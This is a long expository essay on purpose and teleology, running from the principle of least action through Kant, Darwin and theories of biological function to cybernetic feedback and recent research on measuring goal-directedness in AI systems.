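Veldman argues that this picture of a thrifty nature failed more because of the mathematics than because of any philosophical objection to ends or any experiment. If nature were thrifty with some quantity, it should be the same quantity everywhere. But a lever at rest has no path, so its action in the original sense is zero in every position. In a collision we want to know the speeds afterwards, and these do not depend on any path. If a 1-kilogram lump of clay moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2-kilogram lump at rest and sticks to it, Maupertuis could find their final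 speed, *v*, by minimising (3 − *v*)² + 2*v*², which correctly gives 1 metre per second. But this quantity is a sum of squared changes of speed, weighted by mass, and does not involve distance.

The mathematician Leonhard Euler, Maupertuis's ally, tried to prove that the versions of the principle for rest and for motion were equivalent. According to Veldman, he relied on the premise that nature intends to be sparing in both. His proof gave the action the wrong sign, so that a minimum became a maximum, and he wrote that the difference was "of no consequence in Nature itself". The difference doesn't matter for calculation, but it can hardly be of no consequence if nature intends to be sparing. After 1753 Euler stopped discussing ends in connection with action. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle at the centre of mechanics in 1788, called it a simple result of the laws of mechanics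 and not a metaphysical principle.

Jeffrey McDonough, by contrast, cites the episode as evidence that teleology kept a real place in Enlightenment physics. The two views are compatible, since an idea can help people find a principle and still be the wrong explanation of why the principle works.

### A ball in the air for one second

Physicists now usually define action differently. They take a body's kinetic energy *T*, which it has because it is moving, subtract its potential energy *V*, which it has because of its position, and add up the difference over the time of the motion:

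*S* = ∫(*T* − *V*) d*t*

Suppose that someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height one second later. Let *y* be its height in metres and *t* the time in seconds. We can try paths of the form *y* = *at*(1 − *t*), all of which start and finish at height zero. The number *a* is the speed of the throw, and the ball peaks at a height of *a*/4. Its speed at time *t* is *a*(1 − 2*t*). For each kilogram of the ball, the kinetic part of the action is therefore *a*²/6 and the potential part is *ga*/6, where *g* is 9.8. The action per unit mass is

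*S*/*m* = (*a*² − *ga*)/6

| *a* (m/s) | Peak height (m) | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action per unit mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.90 | −3.40 |
| 4.9 | 1.225 | 4.00 | 8.00 | −4.00 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 8.17 | 11.43 | −3.27 |

The last three columns are in joule-seconds per kilogram. A ball that goes higher has more potential energy, which lowers the action, but it has to move faster to get there and back in one second, which raises the action. The action is smallest at *a* = *g*/2, or 4.9. Newton's law gives the same path, because a ball that loses 9.8 metres per second of upward speed every second must leave the hand at 4.9 metres per second to be back after one second.

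The table compares only a few paths of one shape. To see why the method works in general, we can take any path and change it slightly:

1. Add a small change *η*(*t*) to the height at each moment. It must be zero at the start and the finish, because all the paths share those two points.
2. To a first approximation, the action changes by ∫(*m* × velocity × rate of change of *η* + force × *η*) d*t*, where the force is the one that goes with the potential energy.
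3. Integration by parts turns this into ∫(force − *m* × acceleration) × *η* d*t*.
4. The path is "stationary" if this is zero for every small change we might make.
5. If the force differed from mass times acceleration at some moment, a change made only around that moment would alter the action. So on a stationary path, force equals mass times acceleration at every moment, which is Newton's law.

The steps also work in reverse, so a path that obeys Newton's law is stationary. Comparing whole paths therefore gives the same motion as calculating from moment to moment. In this form the method leaves out friction, so it doesn't exactly describe a ball moving through air.

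### When the action is not least

A stationary path need not have the least action. The ground is level at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill and in the middle of a mountain pass. For the thrown ball, the true path is a minimum, even among paths of other shapes, but in some other cases it is not.

Imagine a weight hanging at rest on a spring that would make it bounce once every two seconds. If we measure its height and potential energy from its resting position, its action is zero for as long as it stays there. Compare this with a path on which the weight rises smoothly by 10 centimetres and comes back:

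- Over half a second, the action of this path is about 0.037 joule-seconds per kilogram, so staying at rest is cheaper.
- Over one and a half seconds, its action is about −0.021, so moving is cheaper. The weight stays where it is.

A bigger rise lowers the second figure further, without limit, so no path has the least action. This happens whenever we follow such a spring for more than half a bounce. The action is still least over short enough times, as a defender of economy could reply. But as those times get shorter, the claim gets closer to Newton's law, which involves no destination.

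Light provides an older example. Suppose that a lamp and an observer are in a circular mirrored room with a radius of 5 metres, each 3 metres from the centre on opposite sides. The observer sees the lamp reflected at the point on the wall midway between them. That route is 11.66 metres long, while a route by a point on the wall 2 metres to either side would be 11.48 metres. Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy used curved mirrors to argue against Maupertuis in the 1750s, but Fermat had already considered them in a letter of 1664, *Fermat a M. de*. He replied that light meets a curved mirror as if it met a flat one touching it at that point, and that it takes the shortest path by way of the flat mirror. This gives the correct angle of reflection, but the flat mirror is imaginary, and the light in the room still takes a longer path than the routes to either side.

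Leibniz had made a less restrictive claim. Plaice, in *Pierre Louis Maupertuis and the Principle of Least Action*, quotes his statement that nature acts by the shortest way "or at least by the most determinate way", which seems to allow for a longest path as well as a shortest one. But it is easier to see why a wise planner would want to save something than why he would want a path to be stationary.

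### Who chose the end point?

The ball in the example returns after exactly one second because we only considered paths that do. Glick points out that such explanations take both the initial and final positions as premises. When we ask why light took a particular path between two points, we choose both points, and light isn't trying to reach the second one.

If someone catches the ball after 0.7 seconds, it hasn't fallen short of a goal. Its shorter path is also stationary compared with other paths that end where it was caught, so no interruption could make its flight vain in Aristotle's sense.

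The physicist Max Planck (1858–1947) was more sympathetic to explanations by ends. He thought that the principle of least action came closest to the ideal of theoretical research, and he was impressed that it survived Einstein's theory of relativity when many other laws had to change. In a 1937 lecture on religion and science, he said that the principle adds a final cause to the efficient cause, because we can start from a definite future goal and deduce the events that lead to it.

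Our ability to make such deductions doesn't make the future state a goal. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to work out the dates of ancient eclipses from where the moon is now, and nobody thinks those eclipses happened for the sake of the moon's present position. The two methods also need the same amount of information about the ball. Newton's requires its initial position and velocity, and the other requires its initial and final positions. Sometimes the two positions aren't enough to determine the path. A weight on a spring that starts at the middle of its swing is back there half a bounce later, however hard we pushed it.

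### Feynman's sum over paths

Richard Feynman asked how light finds the right path, and whether it smells the nearby ones. His own formulation of quantum mechanics suggests an answer. To find the probability that a particle goes from one point to another, we add a contribution from every path between them. We can picture each contribution as an arrow of fixed length, whose angle is the path's action divided by *ħ*, a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Near a stationary path, the action hardly changes from one path to the next, so the arrows point nearly the same way and add up. Elsewhere they point in all directions and cancel.

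For everyday objects the cancellation is extreme. For a 100-gram ball, the arrow for a path that peaks 2.5 millimetres higher than the true path turns about 2.5 × 10²⁷ more times than the arrow for the true path. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this explanation completely defeats the teleological reading.

Glick disagrees. He accepts that we can derive, at least approximately, the principle of least action from Feynman's theory, but a derived principle may still describe something real. He also doubts that Feynman's theory provides a mechanism. Its paths lie in an abstract space that represents the positions of all the parts of a system, so it is not clear that anything physically interferes the way ripples on a pond do. Feynman himself seems to have regarded the paths as a device for making predictions.

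Glick is right that the sum over paths doesn't tell us what light or a ball is really doing, but the lack of a mechanism isn't evidence of an end. Feynman's theory also explains why the path taken doesn't always have the least action, which Maupertuis couldn't explain. The arrows line up around a stationary path whether its action is a minimum, a maximum or neither.

Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, is more sympathetic to Leibniz, who held that possible things strive to exist. He proposes that a system moves along all its possible histories at once, as possibilities, and that the one with the least action becomes actual. He takes the paths we compare more seriously than most writers do. But the weight at rest on its spring is a problem for this proposal, because over one and a half seconds none of the weight's possible histories has the least action.

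Glick himself proposes treating the principle as a constraint on how a system can develop over time, like the conservation of energy. He takes the idea from Marc Lange, who holds that a constraint limits which laws of motion are possible, and so would still hold if the actual laws were different. The principle's survival in relativity is some evidence that it is such a constraint, although Lange reports that people have more often regarded it as a coincidence. If Glick is right, the principle can explain a ball's path and isn't just a summary of Newton's law. But a ball doesn't try to conserve energy, and we have no better reason to think that it tries to keep its action stationary.

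## What do biologists and engineers now mean by purpose?

Biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, and engineers say that a torpedo seeks its target. Few of them mean that a mind planned the heart or that the torpedo wants to hit a ship, so philosophers have looked for what else such statements could mean.

### Kant's tree

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), set aside many of the purposes people find in nature. Pines grow well on the sand the sea left behind in northern Europe, but this doesn't show that the sea withdrew for the sake of the pines. Reindeer and driftwood allow people to live in the Arctic, yet we don't see why anyone has to live there. Such usefulness points to a purpose only if the thing that benefits is itself a purpose of nature, and Kant thought we could never settle that by observing nature.

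If a traveller found a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an empty country, he would conclude that a person had drawn it. The hexagon has a purpose, but as a product of art. Kant thought that a product of nature could count as a purpose only if it was both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree:

- It produces other trees of the same kind, so the kind keeps producing itself.
- It grows by turning what it takes in into material of its own.
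- Its parts keep one another alive. The tree produces its leaves, and it dies if someone strips them off again and again.

In an organism, Kant says, every part is both an end and a means. A watch is different because one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch doesn't repair itself or produce other watches.

This sounds like Aristotle's view that living things have ends of their own, but Kant did not claim to know that they do. He called the idea of a natural purpose "regulative" rather than "constitutive", meaning that we can use it to guide research but not to know what things are really like. Anatomists assume that nothing in an animal is useless, so they ask what each part is for. Kant thought they could no more give up this assumption than physicists could give up the assumption that nothing happens by chance.

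Kant's reason is that the human mind understands a material whole as the result of its parts and their forces, but in an organism the parts also seem to depend on the whole. We can make sense of that only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first, as a builder's idea of a house does. A different sort of mind, which grasped wholes directly, might see how mechanical causes produce a tree without any such idea. We therefore have to judge organisms as if someone had designed them, but we can't infer that anyone did. Kant added that appealing to a designer explains nothing, because we don't know how the designer works.

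Kant wanted biologists to take mechanical explanation as far as they could, but he was sure that no human being would ever explain "even a blade of grass" by mechanical causes alone. Michael Ruse, in Bernáth and Kodaj's collection, finds this unsatisfactory because it makes ends indispensable to biologists but keeps those ends out of the real science.

### What Darwin changed

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin explained how useful features could arise without a plan:

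1. Organisms of the same kind differ slightly from one another.
2. They produce more young than can survive.
3. Those with useful differences are more likely to survive and reproduce.
4. Their young tend to inherit these differences.
5. Over many generations, useful differences add up.

Empedocles had also said that the well-equipped survived, but Darwin's theory required only small improvements, which inheritance could preserve, rather than a whole animal coming together by luck.

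Aristotle had accused his opponents of making the usefulness of teeth a coincidence. Darwin could answer that a puppy inherits the tendency to grow sharp front teeth partly because such teeth helped its ancestors eat. The explanation therefore includes the benefit to its ancestors but not the puppy's own future meals.

Darwin could also explain features that have no obvious purpose. A human arm, a horse's foreleg, a bird's wing and a porpoise's flipper contain the same bones in the same order, although they are used for different things. Such patterns had worried William Whewell, an English philosopher who believed that God had designed organisms. The patterns make sense if these animals inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor.

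The American botanist Asa Gray wrote in 1874 that Darwin had brought teleology back into natural science, and Darwin was delighted. Most medieval philosophers would not have called natural selection final causation, because it involves no mind. Pasnau makes this point about the giraffe's neck in an essay in Perler's collection. Darwin's explanations were teleological only in the wider sense that they explained a feature by what it does for the organism.

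It is less clear whether Darwin answered Kant. Darwin could explain why grass is well suited to its surroundings, but selection works only on things that already grow and reproduce. How matter came to organise itself in this way is a separate question. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, but this gap in our knowledge is not evidence that Kant was right about what human beings can ever understand.

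### The heart and its noise

We say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise, even though it regularly does both and the noise can help a doctor detect a problem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) adds that functions are normative. A heart that doesn't pump has failed to do something it ought to do, but a heart that pumped perfectly in silence would not have failed at anything.

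In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel suggested that pumping blood is the heart's function because it provides conditions an animal needs to work properly. He saw that this doesn't explain why animals have hearts, since an artificial pump could do the same job. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel went further in 1961, holding that "the heart's function is to pump blood" means only that animals with a circulatory system don't pump blood unless they have a heart.

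Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues against Nagel that a part can have a function without being necessary. His example is the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood, though a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it.

### Why the heart is there

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a formula that covers both organs and tools. The function of X is Y if

- (a) X is there because it does Y, and
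- (b) Y is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood is the heart's function because it meets two conditions. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Hearts also make a noise, but this fails the first condition, since it isn't why animals have hearts. The second condition rules out cases such as oxygen, which is in our blood because it combines with haemoglobin. Combining with haemoglobin is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there, so it isn't the oxygen's function.

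Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and releases chlorine, which knocks out the scientist who goes to seal it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas because it is there. The formula therefore makes releasing gas the leak's function, which is absurd.

Ruth Millikan's account, known as the selected-effects account, avoids this result. On this account, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things, and what those earlier things did helps to explain why there are copies of them. The leak isn't a copy of anything, so it has no function. A heart descends from earlier hearts, which animals passed on because those hearts pumped. A malformed heart also has such ancestors, so its function is to pump even if it has never done so. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith judged that much of the work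 of the previous twenty years had refined Wright's idea, although several of the writers denied it.

Making history essential to function has an odd consequence. If a freak accident brought molecules together to form an exact duplicate of a healthy dog, its heart would keep it alive as well as any other, but on Millikan's account the heart would have no function, because it would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this, saying that she is describing what functions really are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. She can say the same about William Harvey, who knew that the heart pumps blood but knew nothing of natural selection, just as people knew a good deal about water before anyone discovered that it is H₂O. This reply is reasonable for Harvey but harder to accept for the duplicate dog, whose heart we would surely treat if it began to fail.

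### What the heart contributes

Cummins thinks Wright and his predecessors were wrong to use a part's function to explain why the part is there. That explanation works for an ordinary sundial, because somebody put the pointer there to cast a shadow. But suppose a stone fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and people later used its shadow to tell the time. The stone would then function as a sundial's pointer, but that wouldn't explain why it is there.

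In his view, biologists cite functions to explain how a larger system manages to do something. A factory can produce a car because each worker or machine on the assembly line does a simpler task, in the right order. A part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain one of the whole system's capacities. A function is therefore always relative to an analysis of some capacity, and that analysis must be correct. To explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste, we mention that the heart pumps, but we don't need to mention the noise it makes.

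But Cummins himself raises the objection that we might want to explain the noise. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together they produce a characteristic throbbing. The heart's beat explains the throb, so on this definition producing a throb seems to be the heart's function after all. Cummins replies that such an analysis is hardly worth giving, because it only adds small noises together to get a larger one. Analysing a capacity is most useful when the parts do simpler and different things from the whole, and when it takes a complicated organisation to get from one to the other. He admits that this makes function a matter of degree, and that some philosophers may find this disappointing.

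The reply deals with heart noise but not with cancer, which can kill a patient in a very complicated way. We could analyse how each part of a tumour contributes to the patient's death, and Cummins would have to say that these parts have functions relative to that analysis. He could accept this, because he isn't trying to say what is good for the patient. But a function in his sense need not benefit anything, so it is not an end in Aristotle's sense.

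Cummins and Millikan can both be right, because they ask different questions. A physiologist can work out how blood gets round the body without knowing how hearts evolved. Explaining why animals have hearts does require that history, because part of the answer is what earlier hearts did.

### How the heart keeps itself going

A heart pumps blood that carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart's own muscle, and the body in turn feeds and repairs the heart. Matteo Mossio and other philosophers of biology use this mutual dependence to define function, which recalls Kant's example of a tree and its leaves. As López-Díaz and Gershenson put it, a part has a function insofar as its activity helps maintain or reproduce the organisation that makes that activity possible. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, but making noise is not, because the noise doesn't help maintain the body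 or the heart.

This account does not rely on a history of selection. The duplicate dog's heart would have a function from its first useful beat, since it would be keeping the dog alive. The function would also be intrinsic rather than imposed.

Flames are a standard difficulty for attempts to define function by self-maintenance. A candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick and feeds the flame, so its heat helps to keep it burning, but it is unclear whether that gives the heat a function. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that persistence alone is too weak a test, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They require a system to rebuild the structures that direct its own processes. A cell makes the membranes and enzymes it depends on, while a flame uses up a wick it did not make. A hurricane is a harder case because its winds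 help to sustain the low pressure that drives them, but it has no distinct parts that rebuild one another.

This account has more difficulty explaining failure than Millikan's does. A heart that cannot pump does nothing to maintain the body, so we can't find its function in what it contributes now. We have to compare it with other hearts, which raises the question of why those hearts should set the standard.

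López-Díaz and Gershenson also distinguish having functions from being an agent. In their theory, a system can maintain itself, and even work toward staying alive, without being an agent. It becomes one when its own organisation lets it anticipate possible futures and adjust how it deals with its surroundings to suit them. They propose ways to measure these differences in cells and machines, so that researchers can test whether a system is an agent instead of assuming that everything alive is one.

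### Thermostats and torpedoes

Engineers' idea of purpose comes largely from negative feedback. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C when the room is at 18 °C. The thermostat turns on the boiler, the room warms up, and the thermostat turns the boiler off when the room reaches 20 °C. The result of the heating therefore helps to control the heating. The feedback is negative because the system responds to a difference between the room's temperature and the setting by reducing it.

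A homing torpedo steers in much the same way. Suppose that it is pointing 20 degrees to one side of a ship, and that every second it turns back by *k* times its present error. If the error is *e*, a second later it will be (1 − *k*)*e*. Ignoring any change in the ship's direction as the two move, we get:

| *k* | Start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20° | 10° | 5° | 2.5° |
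| 1.5 | 20° | −10° | 5° | −2.5° |
| 2.5 | 20° | −30° | 45° | −67.5° |

A minus sign means the torpedo is pointing to the other side of the ship. If the torpedo corrects moderately, it settles on its target, perhaps after swinging past it a few times. If it corrects too strongly, each swing is wider than the last and it misses.

When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow described this pattern in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) and suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where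 an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

The paper classifies behaviour by a series of divisions:

- **Active or passive.** An object behaves actively if it supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone doesn't, and neither does a soaring bird.
- **Purposeful or purposeless.** We can interpret purposeful behaviour as directed toward a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A roulette wheel has no such condition. Neither does a clock, although its maker had a purpose.
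- **With or without feedback.** A homing torpedo receives signals from its target all the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim.
- **Predictive or not.** An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee two paths.

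Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour teleological only if it is purposeful and uses feedback. They aren't entirely consistent, because they also say that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback, which doesn't fit their example of a snake that strikes at its prey without feedback. But they had a good reason to emphasise feedback. They thought people had given up on teleology mainly because it seemed to put a cause after its effect, and feedback avoids that problem. A torpedo turns because it is off target now, so the future explosion doesn't have to cause the turn.

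"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes the torpedo as intrinsically purposeful, since it seeks a target by the way it works. A gun does not, even if the person firing it is aiming at something. Engineers still imposed the torpedo's end by deciding that it should seek ships, but the torpedo, unlike a gun, does some of the work of pursuing that end.

### The mouse that isn't there

Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), called the paper "highly original and provocative" but did not accept its account of purpose. He thought that the definition was far too broad and that purpose involves what an agent wants and believes, not just how it behaves. Under the definition, for example, we could interpret a clock that happens to run down exactly at midnight on New Year's Eve as having aimed to do so, because it has reached a definite relation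 in time to another event.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a driver. It might make very little difference to the man trying to escape. But a driver who learns that he is chasing the wrong man may stop, and to explain why, we need to know what he believes.

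People and animals can also pursue things that don't exist, which Israel Scheffler discussed in 1959 as the problem of the missing goal-object. A cat may wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. No signals can come from an absent mouse, so on the 1943 account it is hard to say what guides the cat. This resembles the medieval problem about ends that do not yet exist.

A thermostat suggests part of an answer. If the boiler breaks down on a cold day, the room may never reach 20 °C, but the thermostat will still signal for heat because it compares the room's temperature with a setting inside the device. In the same way, something in the cat's brain may represent a mouse or make the cat wait as if there were one. Buridan had given a similar answer about the doctor with an incurable patient. But if we accept this kind of answer, we can no longer define purpose by behaviour alone, because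 we have to know what is going on inside the cat.

### The ball in the bowl

Other philosophers tried to keep to behaviour but looked at how a thing would behave in many situations. Richard Braithwaite stressed plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Gerd Sommerhoff described a related pattern, in which a system's actions vary with its circumstances in just the way needed to produce the same result. Nagel later used both plasticity and persistence, a system's tendency to return to its course after something disturbs it, as marks of goal-directed behaviour.

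These tests help with the empty mousehole, because what the cat is doing would often catch a mouse if there were one. They don't fully determine its goal, though, because if someone regularly left cream by the hole, waiting there would also be a good way to get cream.

A ball in a bowl also seems to pass both tests. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if we push it away, it rolls back. Yet hardly anyone thinks the ball is trying to reach the bottom.

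Nagel answered that a goal-directed system has to coordinate things that could vary independently. A room's temperature doesn't determine whether the boiler is on, since a room can be cold with the boiler off. It takes a thermostat to connect them. In the bowl, the ball's distance from the bottom already determines the force that pushes it back, so nothing has to coordinate the two.

This difference is real but not sharp. While a thermostat is working, the temperature determines whether the boiler is on, and we can separate the two only by tampering with the system. We can also tamper with the bowl, by flattening it. Nagel could reply that cutting the thermostat's wire leaves the room and the boiler as they were, whereas removing the force on the ball requires changing the surface it rolls on.

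The ball and the cat also differ in how they respond to an obstacle. The ball stops at a ridge halfway down. A cat that can't get through a door may go round to the window, even if this takes it further from its food for a while. A simple homing torpedo is closer to the ball in this respect, since it will keep pushing against a harbour net. Plasticity therefore comes in degrees, and a machine can show persistence without much of it.

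### Guidance from outside

According to the biologist Daniel McShea, goal-directed things show persistence and plasticity because they move within a larger field that guides them. A bacterium swimming toward food is in a field of dissolved chemicals that grow more concentrated near the source. If the bacterium goes off course, the field is still there to redirect it, which explains its persistence. The field also covers a wide area, so the bacterium can reach the food from many starting points, which explains its plasticity. The sound of a ship's engines can guide a homing torpedo in the same way.

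This reverses Aristotle's picture, in which the source of a natural movement lies inside the thing that moves. It is closer to the compass needle and the magnetic field around it. A bacterium also needs the right machinery inside it, since a grain of sand in the same water doesn't swim toward the food. McShea claims that this machinery responds to guidance but the direction comes from the field around the bacterium.

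The field can exist even when the goal does not. Some bacteria swim toward chemicals they can't use as food, and those chemicals guide them just as well. The cat at the empty hole is a harder case because no mouse is there to produce a field. McShea extends his account to such cases by treating wants as larger brain states that direct smaller processes, such as particular thoughts and movements. This seems reasonable, but the word "field" then covers something much less well understood than a chemical gradient.

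A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is still a problem for McShea's account, since gravity and the sides of the bowl surround the ball and guide it there. McShea could accept this as a very simple case of goal-directedness, but the claim would then be only that something outside the ball reliably steers it. Aristotle would still ask how reaching the bottom is good for the ball.

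## How do researchers test whether an AI system pursues a goal?

An engineer who builds a homing torpedo decides what it will seek. An AI system's goals are harder to identify, because much of its behaviour comes from training. Developers train a language model, for example, on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then train it further to be useful. People call a model an agent when it also takes actions, such as running code, although Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term still has no standard definition. Researchers want to know whether these systems pursue the goals users give them, and whether they pursue any others.

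### Dennett's intentional stance

Much of this work starts from a proposal by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. We could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but it is usually much easier to assume that the program wants to win and to look for a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it suggests what bears might do as the climate changes.

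We can already predict a stone's fall from Newton's law, so we gain nothing by supposing that the stone wants to be lower down. But supposing that a chess program wants to win helps a great deal in predicting its next move, which hardly anyone could work out from the circuits.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, perhaps clumsily, than by assuming that it chooses at random. The method has four steps:

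1. Express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For every level of success a system could have, construct a model that succeeds to that degree and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the model that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a purely random prediction.

In symbols, the score is

max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(choice | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

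where *q* is one of the models from the second step and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. If there is only one decision, each model is a noisy maximiser, which picks an option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* times the option's expected utility. When *β* is 0 the model chooses at random, and when *β* is very large it almost always chooses the best option.

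Suppose that a mouse can go left or right and that there is cheese on one side, which it can see. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability *p*, the model that predicts it best does so with the same probability, and the score is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best *β* | Score (nats) |
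|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for 80% and 100%, and the 90% score follows from the same formula. The scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. To see what 0.37 nats means, suppose the mouse makes ten choices and goes to the cheese in nine of them. That result is about 40 times more probable if the mouse has a 90% chance of choosing the cheese each time than if it chooses at random.

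A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since we can predict its choices just as well from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so we can't directly compare scores from different tasks.

The researchers tried the measure on simulated agents that cross a small grid beside a cliff. When the target was a single square, the best possible agent scored 37.8. When any of four squares would do, it scored 18.9, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. They then let an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. For the four-square target, this gave a score of about 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest of the four squares, and a narrower goal than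 the one it had been optimised for predicted that behaviour better.

The score also depends on what we count as an option. If we say that a falling stone could go up, down, left or right, and that its goal is to be lower, it goes down every time and gets the highest possible score, ln 4 (about 1.39). Dennett can avoid this result by comparing the stone's supposed goal with Newton's law, but the measure compares it only with chance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on which variables we choose. For example, they note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is fully directed at its own actions. Measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it produces would therefore tell us little.

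### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. It argues that we have to look beyond what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would lie there in the same way if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

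In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the opposite way 25% of the time. It gets the cheese in 70% of trials if it sets off to the right, and in 30% if it sets off to the left. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. If they instead leave the cheese mostly on the right but make the mouse slip 75% of the time, it will also set off to the left, in order to end up on the right. A falling stone fails this test because it would fall the same way whatever its fall led to.

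A thermostat also fails the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, in the same way, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions while the finished system generally does not. A language model is less clear-cut, because it may act differently without further training if we tell it in the prompt that its actions now have different effects.

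MacDermott and colleagues object that this method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms" that experimenters can change. In a simple example involving a mouse, the method finds an agent only with these labels, although the causal relationships are the same without them. They also prefer a measure that allows for degrees of goal-directedness. But they concede that their own score describes a system only in the conditions where researchers observed it, and that testing it under changed conditions might separate its real goals from those that merely happened to fit the observed behavior.

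### Trying and being able

If a student fails an exam, we can't tell from the mark alone whether she was lazy or didn't understand the subject. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability in AI systems. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

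(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that a model uses its abilities fully, and 0 that it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of a block's height. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17, and the model's real towers 16.5. The model's score is its real improvement over random towers, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the simulated improvement, 2 centimetres, which gives 0.75.

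Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers while random errors disturbed its actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks.

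Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built without taking any more.

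Models sometimes do worse because a conversation has become long. To check whether this explained the failures, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length doesn't fully explain their failures. Encouragement made some difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

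The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general feature of each model.

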